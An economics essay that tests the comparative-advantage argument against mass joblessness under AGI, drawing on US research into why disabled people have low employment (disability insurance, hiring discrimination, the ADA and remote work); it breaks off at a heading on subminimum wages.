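# What chronically low employment among some groups reveals about finding work again after AI

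## Why comparative advantage seems to promise everyone work, and what it leaves out

Comparative advantage is the ability to do a task at a lower opportunity cost (the value of the best alternative given up) than others can. David Ricardo formalised the idea in 1817 to explain why two countries gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, and economists have since applied it to individuals, firms and machines. In debates about artificial intelligence, people use it to answer the fear of mass joblessness, arguing that even if AI became better than people at every task, people would still have something worth trading. The fear is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the economically valuable work people can do.

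Even without AGI, many people have no job although comparative advantage implies that they have something to offer. Disabled people, older workers who lost long-held jobs, and residents of regions whose mines or factories closed have had low employment for decades. How much the principle can reassure everyone else depends partly on what kept these groups out of work. The principle itself is sound, and the discussion starts with a case where it works.

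### Two people and two tasks

A and B can each write reports or make deliveries. A is faster at both, so A has an absolute advantage in both. A report sells for $8 and a delivery for $3.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per hour | 10 | 1 |
| Deliveries per hour | 20 | 4 |
| Deliveries given up for each report | 2 | 4 |
| Reports given up for each delivery | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Value of an hour spent on reports | $80 | $8 |
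| Value of an hour spent on deliveries | $60 | $12 |

A gives up half a report for each delivery, while B gives up only a quarter of one. B therefore has a comparative advantage in deliveries, despite being five times slower at them than A. If B switches from reports to deliveries for an hour, the pair lose one report and gain four deliveries. A can replace the missing report by spending six minutes less on deliveries, which means making two fewer. The pair end up with as many reports as before and two more deliveries, without either working longer. This division of work also pays best at market prices, since an hour of B's time brings in $12 from deliveries against $8 from reports, while an hour of A's brings in $80 from reports against $60 from deliveries.

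The argument holds even if B is bad at both tasks. If B worked at a hundredth of the speed, B would need a hundred hours to write one report or make four deliveries. B would still give up four deliveries to write a report, and so should still deliver. Comparative advantage depends only on the ratio between what a person can do in one task and in another, so it holds very generally but implies little about pay. The slower B has the same comparative advantage as before but produces only 12 cents' worth of deliveries an hour.

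In 2026 Econlib, an economics website, published a version of the argument set among the handloom weavers of Lancashire in the 1800s. A master weaver does everything twice as fast as the apprentice, but leaves the bobbin winding to the apprentice because it would take time away from the loom. The essay applies the same reasoning to AI, which is limited by compute, the computing capacity needed to train and run it, as people are limited by time. Compute spent on a radiologist's conversations with patients and clinicians could have been used to read thousands of other scans, so the radiologist keeps the conversations. The writer Noah Smith also bases his case for human jobs on scarce compute. But the Econlib essay concedes that comparative advantage shows only that both parties gain from trade, not how they divide the gain.

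### From a division of tasks to a job

The example so far has left out what it takes to employ B. Besides wages, an employer has to pay for supervision, space, equipment, insurance, training and the risk of mistakes. Suppose this cost of employing comes to $6 an hour for B. B's deliveries bring in $12 an hour, so an employer can pay B at most $6 an hour without losing money. That is below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, so B has no job despite having a comparative advantage.

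An employer and a worker can strike a deal only if

**value of output − cost of employing ≥ the higher of the reservation wage and the wage floor.**

The value of output here is the worker's marginal product, meaning the extra output the employer gets from having this worker, valued at its selling price. The reservation wage is the lowest wage the person would accept for the job, given benefits, health, travel and other options. The wage floor is the lowest wage that law, collective agreement or custom allows.

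Each term can block the job by itself, and the remedy depends on which one does. If an employer finds a way to supervise B for $4 an hour instead of $6, it can pay B $8 and the job exists. A rise in the price of a delivery to $3.50 would do the same. Abolishing the minimum wage would also create the job, at $6 an hour or less, but only if B would accept that wage. If B will not work for less than $8, because working would mean losing benefits or making a long and expensive journey, abolishing the minimum wage would not create the job.

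The cost of employing someone also takes up a larger share of a less productive worker's output. If A costs the same $6 an hour to employ as B, that is 7.5% of what A produces on reports, but half of what B produces. The cost of a manager's time, a desk or an insurance premium does not shrink because a worker produces less, so an expense that is negligible for a highly productive worker can determine whether a less productive one is hired.

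Ricardo's theorem is about producers who trade, so B might do without an employer and deliver parcels for a fee. The minimum wage would no longer be an obstacle, but B would have to find the customers and pay for the vehicle and the insurance. If these also cost $6 an hour, B is left with $6, and whether the work is worth doing again depends on B's reservation wage.

People who use comparative advantage to answer fears about AI often merge three claims: that some division of tasks produces a gain, that a job exists, and that the job pays enough to live on. Ricardo's theorem establishes the first. It assumes A and B are already working and shows who should do what, but it leaves out the cost of bringing B into the firm. A job exists only if the hiring condition also holds, and B's case shows that it can fail.

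Whether a job pays enough to live on also depends on the price of food and rent, which the comparison between A and B leaves out. Suppose cheap machines cut the prices of reports and deliveries by nine tenths, to 80 cents and 30 cents. Deliveries still earn B more than reports do, so the division of tasks stays the same, but B's hour is now worth $1.20. Unless food and housing have become cheaper by a similar proportion, B cannot live on that, even with no minimum wage and no costs to the employer. The gain from trade does not protect B against such a fall, because it is a gain over what B could have produced alone, not over what B earned last year. Around a fifth of people in Africa do not get enough to eat and about a billion cannot afford a healthy diet, although many of them work and gain from trade as Ricardo's theorem describes.

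### Workers an employer would refuse at a zero wage

An employer would hire B at a low enough wage, and only the law or B's own alternatives prevent B from working for that wage. Economists have also described workers whom a firm would turn away even if they offered to work for free.

George A. Akerlof set out one such theory in "Jobs as Dam Sites", a 1981 article in the *Review of Economic Studies*. A small dam may store water usefully and still waste its valley, because the valley has room for only one dam and a bigger one would store more. A job can be like the valley. Suppose a delivery firm has one van and no way of getting another. A third driver, C, makes 10 deliveries an hour, worth $30, and earns $15, which leaves the firm $15. B makes four deliveries an hour, worth $12. Even if B worked for nothing, the firm would keep only $12 an hour, so B would have to pay it $3 an hour to match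 what it keeps with C. B's work is useful, but it brings in less than the firm would keep by giving the van to C. In the hiring condition, those lost earnings are part of the cost of employing B.

The argument depends on the van being scarce. If the firm could rent any number of vans at $4 an hour, it could hire both C and B, and pay B up to $8. Given enough time, firms can usually buy more vans, build more workshops and open more branches, so an economist who thinks expansion is easy will expect such jobs to multiply until weaker workers get them too. The argument is stronger where the scarce thing is hard to copy, such as a good manager's attention or a site in a crowded city.

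*Who Gets Hired?* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2015) presents a related model that includes both comparative advantage and unemployment. Firms in the model have a fixed number of openings, or slots. Each firm has a difficult job, such as programming, and an easy one, such as data entry. Abler workers do better in both, but their lead is larger in the difficult job, so a firm that fills both jobs gives the difficult one to the abler worker, as comparative advantage prescribes. Because search is costly, each firm interviews only two applicants. If neither is good enough to program, the firm hires the better one for data entry and rejects the other. The rejected applicant could have done the data entry at a profit, but lost the slot because somebody slightly better happened to apply for it.

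Lazear and his co-authors assume that everyone can produce more in the easy job than the value of staying at home, so no worker in their model is too unproductive to employ. Less able workers still go without work more often, because they can fill only the easy jobs while abler workers can fill either kind. The authors report that four sets of data support the model's predictions, including that unemployment is higher among the less educated and vacancies are more common in difficult jobs. But the model produces frictional unemployment, which comes from the time and luck involved in finding a match. A worker who loses out today may find an open slot next month, so this kind of unemployment can't by itself explain decades of low employment in a whole group.

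The second theory of refusal at a zero wage concerns damage to other people's work. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took his title from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the temperature at launch. Many products are like this: one badly done task can ruin the value of all the others. Kremer defined a worker's skill, q, as the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does a task. A worker with a q of 0.95 might do the task perfectly 95% of the time and wreck the product the other 5%. Leaving capital aside, the expected output of a team doing n tasks is

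**full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.**

Because the skills multiply, a firm cannot make up for one low-skilled worker by adding another. A restaurant, for example, cannot replace a good chef with two mediocre ones.

If a product requires five tasks and is worth $1,000 an hour when everything goes right, five workers with a q of 0.95 produce about $774 an hour on average. In the model's equilibrium, where firms make no profit, each of them earns about $155. If a worker whose q is 0.5 replaces one of the five, output falls to about $407, but the other four workers' wages still total $619. The firm therefore loses $212 an hour before paying the new worker anything. Kremer makes this point with a bricklayer whose skill does not match that of the firm's carpenters, electricians and plumbers. The firm could make an offer, but the wage would be far below what the bricklayer could earn elsewhere and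 "might even be negative".

In Kremer's equilibrium everybody has a job, because workers of similar skill end up together. Five workers with a q of 0.5 can form their own firm, which produces about $31 an hour, or $6.25 for each member. The model explains why a particular firm would refuse to hire someone, and Kremer offered it as support for theories in which people are out of work while they search for the right match. It does not produce mass joblessness by itself, because that would require something to stop weaker workers from working with one another. Kremer's assumptions leave out the most likely obstacles: his workers have no alternative use for their time, his firms bear no cost of employing them, and there is no minimum wage. With any of these obstacles present, a job that yields $6.25 an hour may not exist. Also, in many jobs, such as sweeping a yard, one worker's mistakes don't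 spoil anyone else's work. A worker shut out of O-ring production can look for jobs of that sort, provided there are enough of them.

### Joblessness as a counterexample

The economist Tyler Cowen brought several of these points together in a 2013 blog post on Marginal Revolution, *Why the theory of comparative advantage is overrated*, which lists seven reservations. He accepted that the theorem is proven but doubted how much it explains. He wrote that the theory fits poorly with the fact that long-term unemployment is possible, and he recalled the horses that went to the glue factory. He also pointed out that the lawyer and the typist of the textbook example work in the same office and affect each other, so O-ring effects may matter more than comparative advantage.

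Cowen also points out that comparative advantage is a static idea, and a person who follows it into a job with nothing to learn may do badly in the long run. B, who makes deliveries because deliveries are best today, never gets better at reports. Cowen's other point is that once production needs more than labour, nobody can work out comparative advantage from a table of hours. That takes market prices, which themselves depend on who has specialised in what. The example took the prices of $8 for a report and $3 for a delivery as given, but they would not be given in an economy where machines write most of the reports.

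The same disagreement ran through the dispute over "zero marginal product" workers after the 2008 recession. Cafe Hayek's *Bryan Caplan and the Zero-Marginal-Productivity Hypothesis* (2011) objected that even the least skilled worker can produce something of value. Cowen replied, in Marginal Revolution's *ZMP workers and morale externalities*, that some workers harm their colleagues' morale so much that no employer wants them at any wage. The two sides still agreed on much in this exchange, parts of which Caplan (2013) reproduced. Cowen called finding such people something to do "trivially easy", so he accepted that there was useful work for them but denied that anyone would employ them to do it.

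The same observation appears in more recent online debates about AGI. One participant compares people in an economy full of AI systems to Carl, a worker in the bottom percentile who struggles to get any job. The participant argues that many people like Carl exist today, so any theory that implies they cannot exist must be wrong. The weaker claim that overall unemployment will stay low is not much help either, because in an economy with a hundred AI workers for every person, the unemployment rate would be about 1% if every AI had work and no person did.

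Another example in these debates is a moody seven-year-old. No office or high-tech factory would hire him, and most would pay to keep him out, because he would get in the way and break things. If the law let him start a company, it would never grow beyond a lemonade stand, because he would be competing with far more capable adults. People would be in the same position relative to advanced AI. In the terms used above, the child's marginal product in the factory is negative, as in Kremer's mismatched team, and self-employment would not solve the problem.

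The example of the child is misleading, however, because law and custom keep seven-year-olds out of factories regardless of what they could produce there. In the early nineteenth century, many children not much older did paid work in textile mills, where the tasks were simple and adults stood close by. Whether someone is employable therefore depends on how firms arrange the work and what the law permits, as well as on the person. As firms adopt AI, they could redesign work around machines and leave less room for people, or they could design it to suit people if they wanted to employ them.

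A post on an online forum extends the point to the whole population. It notes that some people with cognitive disabilities have a market wage well below the legal minimum. If AGI can do everything better and more cheaply, the post argues, then for the purposes of the argument everyone becomes disabled relative to the machines. The post accepts that comparative advantage applies in almost any circumstances. Comparative advantage determines which worker should do which task to maximise output, but wages can still fall to zero if AI labour is cheap and new AI workers are easy to create. The exceptions are jobs in which customers want a human being, such as entertainment, professional sport and companionship, and no economic law ensures that there will be enough of these jobs for everyone looking for work.

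One person who wants work, could do something useful and cannot find a job is enough to refute the claim that comparative advantage guarantees everybody one. The counterexample is much weaker as a forecast, because it assumes that Carl is out of work for the reason that would apply to everyone under AGI, which is that machines or other people produce so much more. Carl might instead be out of work because his bus does not run early enough, or because employers wrongly expect him to be slow. If so, his case offers little guidance about a world of cheap machine labour. Assessing the forecast therefore requires finding out why people like Carl have no work, and the first step is to count them.

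### Counting people without work

The unemployment rate is the share of people working or actively looking for work who have no job, so it leaves out those who have stopped looking. The employment rate, or employment-population ratio, is the share of a population that has a job.

The unemployment rate and the employment rate can give very different pictures where joblessness lasts. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults of working age, of whom 700 have jobs, 50 are looking for one and 250 are doing neither. The employment rate is 70% and the unemployment rate is 50 out of 750, or 6.7%. Then a factory closes and 100 people lose their jobs. While they search, the employment rate is 60% and the unemployment rate is 20%. After a year or two, all 100 give up looking, some to retire early, some to claim disability benefits and some to look after relatives. Unemployment drops to 50 out of 650, or 7.7%,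 so the town appears to have nearly recovered, but the employment rate is still 60%.

The employment rate is therefore the better guide for people who have been out of work a long time. But it counts a few hours of work a week as a job, and it groups jobless people who want to work with students, pensioners and parents who don't. Comparing people of similar ages reduces the second problem, and asking those without jobs whether they want one reduces it further.

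Low employment is not by itself evidence of low productivity, because productivity is only one term in the hiring condition. Two groups can be equally productive and have very different employment rates because one of them is more expensive to insure or supervise, lives further from the jobs, or would lose more in benefits by working. In the simplest models of how workers are matched to jobs, only the least productive workers are ever unemployed, and unemployment never coexists with unfilled vacancies. Real labour markets have both at once. Lazear and colleagues point out that when two equally qualified people apply for one opening, one gets it and the other keeps looking. An outsider who saw only the result could easily think the difference was due to ability when it was due to luck.

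Employers' preferences can produce the same pattern. Yellen (1984), in *Efficiency Wage Models of Unemployment*, reviewed theories in which firms pay more than they need to because a lower wage would reduce effort and loyalty or drive away good staff. Such firms will not hire an outsider who offers to do the job for less. They also always have more applicants than openings, so an employer who dislikes a certain group can pass over its members at no cost and hire equally good candidates at the same wage. Without such queues, this discrimination would cost the employer money.

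Being unemployed can itself make it harder to find a job. Researchers in Sweden used an online CV database that showed them exactly what employers saw, and found that firms were less likely to contact an unemployed applicant than an otherwise identical one who had a job. So people who lose their jobs when a mine closes can become harder to place each month, even if they are still just as good at the work.

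## Disabled people in the United States

In 2025, 22.8% of disabled Americans aged 16 and over had a job, compared with 65.2% of other Americans, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People with a Disability* (2026). Part of that difference is due to age. Half of disabled people are 65 or older, an age at which few people work, compared with about 18% of everyone else. Among people aged 16 to 64, the rates were 38.1% and 74.8%, still a gap of almost 37 percentage points.

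| Age | Disabled people with a job | Other people with a job | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–19 | 22.1% | 31.6% | 9.5 |
| 20–24 | 42.3% | 66.9% | 24.6 |
| 25–34 | 51.4% | 81.8% | 30.4 |
| 35–44 | 47.1% | 84.0% | 36.9 |
| 45–54 | 39.3% | 83.8% | 44.5 |
| 55–64 | 28.8% | 71.0% | 42.2 |

Age explains little of the employment gap between disabled people and others. Working-age disabled people tend to be older, but if they had the same mix of ages as other people and kept their own employment rate at each age, only 40.6% of them would work, instead of 38.1%. Education doesn't account for the gap either. Among people aged 25 and over, 24% of disabled people have a degree, compared with 42% of others, but disabled people are much less likely to work at every level of education.

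### Who counts as disabled, and who wants a job

The figures come from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. Interviewers ask whether anyone in the household is deaf or blind, or has serious difficulty hearing, seeing (even with glasses), concentrating, remembering, making decisions, walking or climbing stairs. They also ask whether anyone has difficulty doing errands alone, dressing or bathing. Anyone with at least one "yes" counts as disabled. None of the questions is about work, so the group includes both a deaf programmer with a long career and a person with advanced dementia. It leaves out someone whose bad back prevents them from lifting things but not from climbing stairs.

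In 2025, 10.1 million of the 17.4 million disabled people aged 16 to 64 were outside the labour force, meaning they neither had a job nor were looking for one. Only 576,000 of them (5.7%) told interviewers they wanted a job, compared with 10.5% of people without a disability who were outside the labour force. If every disabled person who wanted work had found it, including the 643,000 who were actively looking, the employment rate for disabled people would have been 45%, still 30 percentage points below the rate for people without a disability.

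Some of these people are certainly too ill to work, and about four in ten are between 55 and 64, when many people retire. But that doesn't show that most of the gap is voluntary or unavoidable. People probably answer the question based on the jobs they know of, the journey to work, the hours and the benefits they might lose, so their answers can change when the jobs do. When employment among disabled people rose after 2020, the extra workers came from outside the labour force, while the number of unemployed disabled people barely changed.

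### Disability insurance and the capacity to work

One explanation for the gap is that many disabled people cannot do much paid work, and another is that benefits discourage those who could work from doing so. The two are hard to separate because people qualify for benefits by showing that they cannot work. Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI), the federal benefit for disabled people with a work history, requires a condition that prevents "substantial gainful activity" and is expected to last at least a year or end in death.

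SSDI can considerably raise the lowest wage a person will accept. In the early 2010s the average benefit was about $1,129 a month. Recipients could earn more than $1,040 a month for up to twelve months as a trial, but afterwards they lost the whole benefit in any month when they went over that limit. If someone receiving the average benefit then raised their monthly earnings from $1,000 to $1,100, their total income would have fallen from $2,129 to $1,100.

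The number of people receiving disability insurance grew quickly in the 1960s and 1970s, just as older men were leaving the labour force. The economist Donald Parsons estimated in 1980 that the insurance could explain the entire decline in older men's participation. He compared men whose benefits would replace a large share of their earnings with men whose benefits would replace less. But the first group are mostly men with low wages, who are more likely to stop working anyway. Bound (1989), in *The Health and Earnings of Rejected Disability Insurance Applicants*, showed the problem by repeating the analysis on men who had never applied for the benefit. He found nearly the same relationship, although the benefit could hardly have caused it.

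Bound instead looked at men whose applications had been rejected. They should be healthier on average than men who were accepted, so the share of them who work should be an upper limit on the share of recipients who would work if there were no benefit. Using surveys from 1972 and 1978, he studied men aged 45 to 64 who had worked long enough to qualify and had applied at least 18 months earlier. Less than a third were working when surveyed, and less than half had worked at any time in the previous year. Those who had worked typically earned less than half as much as other men their age.

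Other evidence suggests that poor health kept many of these men from working. In a study from 1969, teams of doctors, psychologists and vocational counsellors assessed applicants independently. They judged 36% of the rejected applicants incapable of any work and another 12% capable of working only at home or in a sheltered setting. Applicants accepted under the official screening tended to be sicker than those rejected. Among people who applied in 1967, 40% of those accepted had died by 1973, compared with 14% of those rejected. Bound calculated that disability insurance could explain at most about 40% of the fall in labour force participation among men aged 45 to 54, and about a quarter among men aged 55 to 64.

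Parsons objected in 1991 that applying for the benefit could damage a man's prospects. Applicants have to stay out of substantial work while they wait for a decision, and their skills and contacts may fade. If so, rejected applicants work less than if they had never applied, and their employment rate is no longer an upper limit. Bound had already considered this in his 1989 paper and thought the effect was small. The first decision took only about two months, and among men rejected in 1967 who neither appealed nor successfully reapplied, only about 42% worked at any time in 1972. The objection became stronger as waiting times grew. By 2006, a case that reached a judge on appeal took more than two years on average.

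Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, later found a way to compare applicants who were equally healthy. They used the records of about 2.2 million applications decided in 2005 and 2006. Software assigned most cases to the next available examiner, and examiners' initial approval rates ranged from about 17% at the strict end to about 64% at the lenient end. Two people with the same condition could therefore get different decisions by chance.

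For applications decided in 2006, when the examiner's approval rate was 10 percentage points higher, about 24 more of every 1,000 applicants ended up with benefits and about 7 fewer were working two years later. If the examiner affected work only through the benefit, about 28% of those extra recipients would have had a job without the benefit. Anyone who earned more than $1,000 in a year counted as employed, and many of these jobs would have been small. On average, the extra recipients would have earned only a quarter to a half of what they earned before applying.

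The estimate of 28% applies only to the 23% of applicants whose outcome depended on their examiner. Another 57% would have received benefits eventually whoever examined them, and 20% would never have received them. Among the 23%, the effect was indistinguishable from zero for those with the most severe impairments and exceeded 50 percentage points for those with the least severe. People in this group were also more likely than other applicants to have a mental disorder and to have had very low earnings.

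These results put rough limits on how many recipients could work. Maestas and colleagues estimated that about 12% of new recipients got the benefit only because of which examiner handled their case. If 28% of this group could work and nobody else could, three or four in every 100 new recipients would have a job without the benefit. If all recipients were as able to work as this group, 28 in 100 would. The true number is probably between the two, because the people every examiner would accept have more serious conditions. It could be somewhat higher if Parsons was right about waiting. A rough correction for the time rejected applicants spent on appeals raised the estimate from 28 to about 35 percentage points.

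For people who applied in 2005, the effect also shrank from 28 points after two years to 16 after four. The researchers doubted that the 2008 recession was the main reason, because the effect did not vary clearly with state unemployment rates. Rejected applicants may have found jobs but been unable to keep them. *The Employment Effects of Social Security Disability Insurance* (2008), which repeated Bound's analysis with newer records, confirmed that rejected older men seldom work but found substantial employment among younger rejected applicants.

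Whether an impairment keeps someone from working depends partly on the jobs available to them. Of the applicants for disability benefits who had earned the most before applying, 74% had impairments that every examiner would have accepted, compared with 33% of those who had earned the least. Maestas and colleagues take this as a sign that poor job prospects lead low-paid workers with milder conditions to apply, much as the loss of mining jobs increased disability claims in parts of Britain.

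### How employers respond to applicants

Benefits cannot be the whole explanation, because disabled people who don't receive them also have low employment. In 2013, among working-age people with no disability income, 48% of disabled people had a job, compared with 77% of others. One reason could be that employers turn down disabled applicants who could do the work.

Ameri, Schur and colleagues (2018), in *The Disability Employment Puzzle*, tested this by sending fictitious applications to 6,016 advertised accounting jobs. A third of the cover letters disclosed a spinal cord injury, a third disclosed Asperger's syndrome, and a third mentioned no disability. They chose accounting because neither condition should make someone much less productive at it. Half of the CVs described new graduates and half described certified accountants with six years' experience. All the letters mentioned voluntary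 work for a disability organisation, and those that disclosed a disability added that it would not affect the applicant's work.

Employers showed interest in 6.6% of the applicants without a disability and 4.9% of those with one, a difference of 26%. The two disabilities had about the same effect, which suggests that employers were not just worried about the social skills of people with Asperger's. Better qualifications did not narrow the gap. Among experienced accountants, employers' interest was 34% lower for those with a disability, and the gap in percentage points was about three times as large as among new graduates. Disabled applicants were also 11% less likely to be invited to an interview, a narrower measure of interest, but this difference could be due to chance.

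The experiment is good evidence of discrimination because the applicants were otherwise equivalent. It may understate the problem, since some employers probably never read the cover letter. But most real applicants would not disclose a disability at this stage, and those who can hide it may avoid the penalty until later. The result also applies only to skilled people in one occupation. Ameri and colleagues note that experiments in Europe produced larger effects. In Belgium, employers responded 47% less often to applicants who were blind, deaf or autistic. In France, well-qualified applicants without a disability were 1.8 times as likely to get a positive response as equally qualified applicants with paraplegia. Among moderately qualified applicants, the ratio was 3.2.

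The experiment does not show why employers were less interested. They may have disliked the idea of working with a disabled person, wrongly expected that person to do the job badly, or worried about having to pay for changes to the workplace.

### The cost of employing and the Americans with Disabilities Act

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which took effect in July 1992, bans discrimination against disabled workers in hiring, firing and pay. It also requires employers to make "reasonable accommodation" for them, such as wheelchair access, special equipment or different hours. The law first covered firms with at least 25 employees, and from 1994 those with at least 15.

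Acemoglu and Angrist (2001), in *Consequences of Employment Protection?*, pointed out that such a law could either raise or lower disabled employment. In a simplified version of their model, a firm takes on disabled workers until

**value of output = wage + net cost of accommodation + expected cost of lawsuits over firing − expected cost of lawsuits over not hiring.**

If an accommodation costs more than it adds to a worker's output, the firm bears the difference. The risk that a worker will sue after being fired also makes hiring more expensive. The firm cannot recover these costs by paying disabled workers less, because the ADA requires equal pay for the same job, which acts as a wage floor. The law also gives firms a reason to hire disabled applicants, because rejecting them risks a lawsuit. But most complaints were of the kind that discourages hiring. Of those filed with the federal regulator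 up to September 1997, 63% were about dismissal and similar treatment, and only 9% were about hiring.

Acemoglu and Angrist compared the employment of disabled and other people from 1988 to 1997. After the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect, disabled men of all working ages and disabled women under 40 became less likely to work relative to others, while their relative wages did not change. The results for women over 40 were unclear. The growth of disability benefits in the same years did not seem to explain the decline in employment. The decline was larger in states with more complaints and in medium-sized firms, which the law covered but which could absorb the costs less easily than large firms. Firms hired fewer disabled people, but disabled workers left or lost their jobs about as often as before. This suggests that the cost of accommodation reduced hiring more than the fear of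 lawsuits over firing did.

Other economists dispute how much of the decline the ADA caused. Jolls and Prescott (2004), in *Disaggregating Employment Protection*, compared states whose disability laws differed before the ADA. They attributed the immediate fall in employment to the accommodation requirement, but concluded that the later decline had other causes. Several other studies, listed by Ameri and colleagues, found no decline when they used different measures of disability or different methods. The definition of disability is a serious problem because the data Acemoglu and Angrist used identify people as disabled by whether health limits their work. Someone whose employer has solved the problem may stop reporting a limitation, so the employment figures for disabled people could leave out some of those the law helped.

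Evidence from hiring also casts doubt on the idea that the ADA still keeps disabled people out of work. In the accounting experiment, the gap in employers' interest was largest among private firms with fewer than 15 employees, which the ADA does not cover. When California broadened its own disability law in 2001, employment among disabled people there improved relative to other states.

Typical accommodations are also cheap. In a survey of employers who had asked a government-backed service for advice in the 1990s, the average cost was $930. Spread over a year of full-time work (2,000 hours), that is about 47 cents an hour, which would rarely deter an employer from creating a job. However, the average includes only accommodations that employers actually made. If adapting a job would cost $20,000, the firm might never hire the person, and the cost would not appear in the survey. For some people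 with severe impairments, the low value of their output limits employment more than the cost of accommodations does, and some employers have legally paid them less than the minimum wage or used subsidies and job coaches.

### The rise after 2020

For decades, neither the law nor a growing economy did much to narrow the gap. After the 2008 recession, disabled people recovered later than others. Their unemployment rate was still rising in 2011, when it reached 15%, while the rate for others had already begun to fall, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment rate for people with a disability rose to 8.3 percent* (2026). In the recovery from the pandemic, by contrast, disabled people's unemployment rate was close to its 2019 level by 2022 (7.6%, compared with 7.3%), and a larger share of them had jobs than before the pandemic.

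Two changes could explain this. Many more jobs could be done from home, which spares people a difficult commute and lets them control their surroundings and rest when they need to. Employers were also short of workers, so they may have hired people they would previously have turned down. Because both changes happened at once, the overall rise isn't enough to determine which was responsible.

Ne'eman and Maestas (2023), the first to document the rise, compared jobs that people could do remotely with jobs that they could not. According to the summary of their findings in *Work from Home and Disability Employment* (Bloom, Dahl and Rooth, 2026), disabled employment rose more in the remote-capable jobs between April 2021 and June 2022. A worker shortage that affected all jobs equally could not explain that difference, but a hiring boom concentrated in office work could, and the period studied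 was still unusual.

Bloom and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing 86 groups of occupations in 2018–19 with the same groups between July 2022 and June 2024, when overall employment had recovered. Working from home rose by 36 percentage points in computing occupations, for example, but by only 4 points among teachers. If remote work helps disabled people, their employment should have risen more in computing than in teaching.

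The researchers dealt with several other explanations:

- **Demand from disabled workers themselves.** Disabled workers might push employers to offer remote work, which would reverse cause and effect. The researchers therefore measured remote work only among people without a disability.
- **Changes in who counts as disabled.** The number of people reporting difficulty with memory or concentration rose from about 6 million to more than 7 million after the pandemic, and the newcomers may have had milder problems. The main analysis leaves out everyone with such difficulties and covers only what the authors call physical disabilities.
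- **A tight labour market.** If an occupation was growing for everyone, employers in it might have become less choosy. The researchers adjusted for the growth in employment of people without a disability in each occupation. As a further check, they predicted the rise in remote work from how suitable each occupation had been for it before the pandemic.

Full-time employment of people with physical disabilities rose by about 1% for every extra percentage point of remote work in an occupation. The estimate was about 1.3% when based on how suitable occupations were for remote work before the pandemic. Remote work rose by 9 points on average, which would explain between 68% and 85% of the 13.5% rise in this group's full-time employment. Adjusting for the tight labour market barely changed the estimate.

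The evidence is weaker for employment as a whole. The main estimate is a 0.6% rise for each percentage point of remote work, but it is more uncertain, and the estimate based on suitability for remote work is not statistically significant. Taken at face value, 0.6% would account for a little under half of the 12.4% rise in the number of disabled people with any job. Some of the gain in full-time work may therefore have come from part-timers who increased their hours. The adjustment for a tight labour market is also imperfect. An occupation with a severe shortage of workers may grow slowly because firms can't fill their vacancies, and no vacancy data exist at the level of detail the researchers needed.

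Bloom and colleagues infer from wages that remote work helped mainly by making more disabled people willing and able to take jobs, which in the hiring condition means a lower reservation wage. Disabled workers' pay fell by 1.4% in occupations with a lot of remote work and rose by 2.5% in those with little. If employers had been competing harder to hire them, pay would have risen where remote work was common. The inference is not certain, because average pay could also have fallen if the new workers had less experience, but it fits with the fact that they came from outside the labour force. People who became disabled while in work were also 11% more likely to still have a job a year later than people in the same position before the pandemic.

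Before the pandemic, employers could have offered remote work as an accommodation under the ADA, but many thought it too costly, and regulators and courts mostly ruled that they did not have to. During the pandemic, firms reorganised work for everyone, and remote work, which had been expensive to arrange for one person, became part of the ordinary job.

The gain has lasted so far. Bloom and colleagues put the employment rate of disabled people at 32% as of 2020. The US Labor Department's Office of Disability Employment Policy reports an average of 38.3% for ages 16 to 64 over the year to June 2026, and 38.0% for June alone. The share of disabled people working or looking for work reached a record 42.8% in November 2025 and fell to 41.1% by April 2026, according to Disability Insider's *Employment of persons with disabilities declines, near record high* (2026). Researchers quoted in that article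 describe a plateau after the pandemic recovery, with monthly fluctuations.

The labour market has become harder for disabled job seekers. The unemployment rate for disabled people rose from 7.2% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2025, and among those aged 16 to 64 it was 9.2% in June 2026. If a shortage of workers had been the only reason their employment rose, much of that gain would probably have disappeared by now. This is a rough test, because the market has weakened only moderately and a deep recession could still undo the gain.

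### How much of the gap each explanation covers

The explanations overlap, so their contributions cannot be added together to account for the 37-point gap among people of working age. For example, a disabled accountant may apply for benefits because employers keep turning her down. But the estimates give a rough idea of how much each explanation contributes.

Disability insurance probably accounts for less than a third of the gap. In 2019, about 30% of people with a physical disability received it. If the same share of all disabled people did, and 28% to 35% of those recipients would otherwise work, the employment rate of disabled people would be 8 to 11 points higher without the benefit. That range is probably too high, because many recipients are much sicker than the people the 28% to 35% estimates are based on. If only the 12% of recipients whose acceptance depended on their examiner could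 work, and 28% of them did, the increase would be about 1 point. Neither calculation includes the effects of other benefits, or people who avoid work while they apply.

The effect of discrimination is harder to express in percentage points. Discrimination lowers an applicant's chance of a response, but most disabled people without jobs are not applying. If disabled job seekers had the same unemployment rate as others and nobody else started looking, the employment rate of disabled people would rise only from 38.1% to about 40%. Discrimination could explain much more than that only if it worked mainly by discouraging people from looking for work, pushing them out of jobs or holding back their careers. Surveys and experiments suggest that this happens, but none measured how often.

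The ADA cannot have caused the employment gap, which predates it. The law may have reduced employment in the early 1990s by raising the cost of employing disabled workers, but there is only weak evidence that this effect lasted. It is still unknown how many people are out of work because adapting a job for them would be expensive, since the recorded costs come from jobs that employers did adapt.

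Remote work has closed about 3 percentage points of the gap, if we apply the estimates of Bloom and colleagues to the 28% of people with physical disabilities who worked full-time before the pandemic. This is a modest share, but it came from one change in how firms organise work, which reached only some occupations and was not designed for disabled people. Other changes might help people whom remote work cannot, such as those without the qualifications for office jobs.

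More than half of the gap has no measured cause. Poor health must account for a good part of it, because many rejected applicants could not work even when they had no benefit to lose. But nobody has measured what the 10 million disabled people of working age outside the labour force could produce in jobs that suited them, or what it would cost to employ them.

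## Subminimum pay, wage subsidies and supported jobs

Three kinds of policy each change a different part of the hiring condition. A US rule lets employers pay some disabled workers less than the minimum wage, wage subsidies cover part of the employer's costs, and supported employment programs find people suitable work and help them do it. The results of these policies give some idea of which obstacle matters most.

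### How section 14(c) sets a wage

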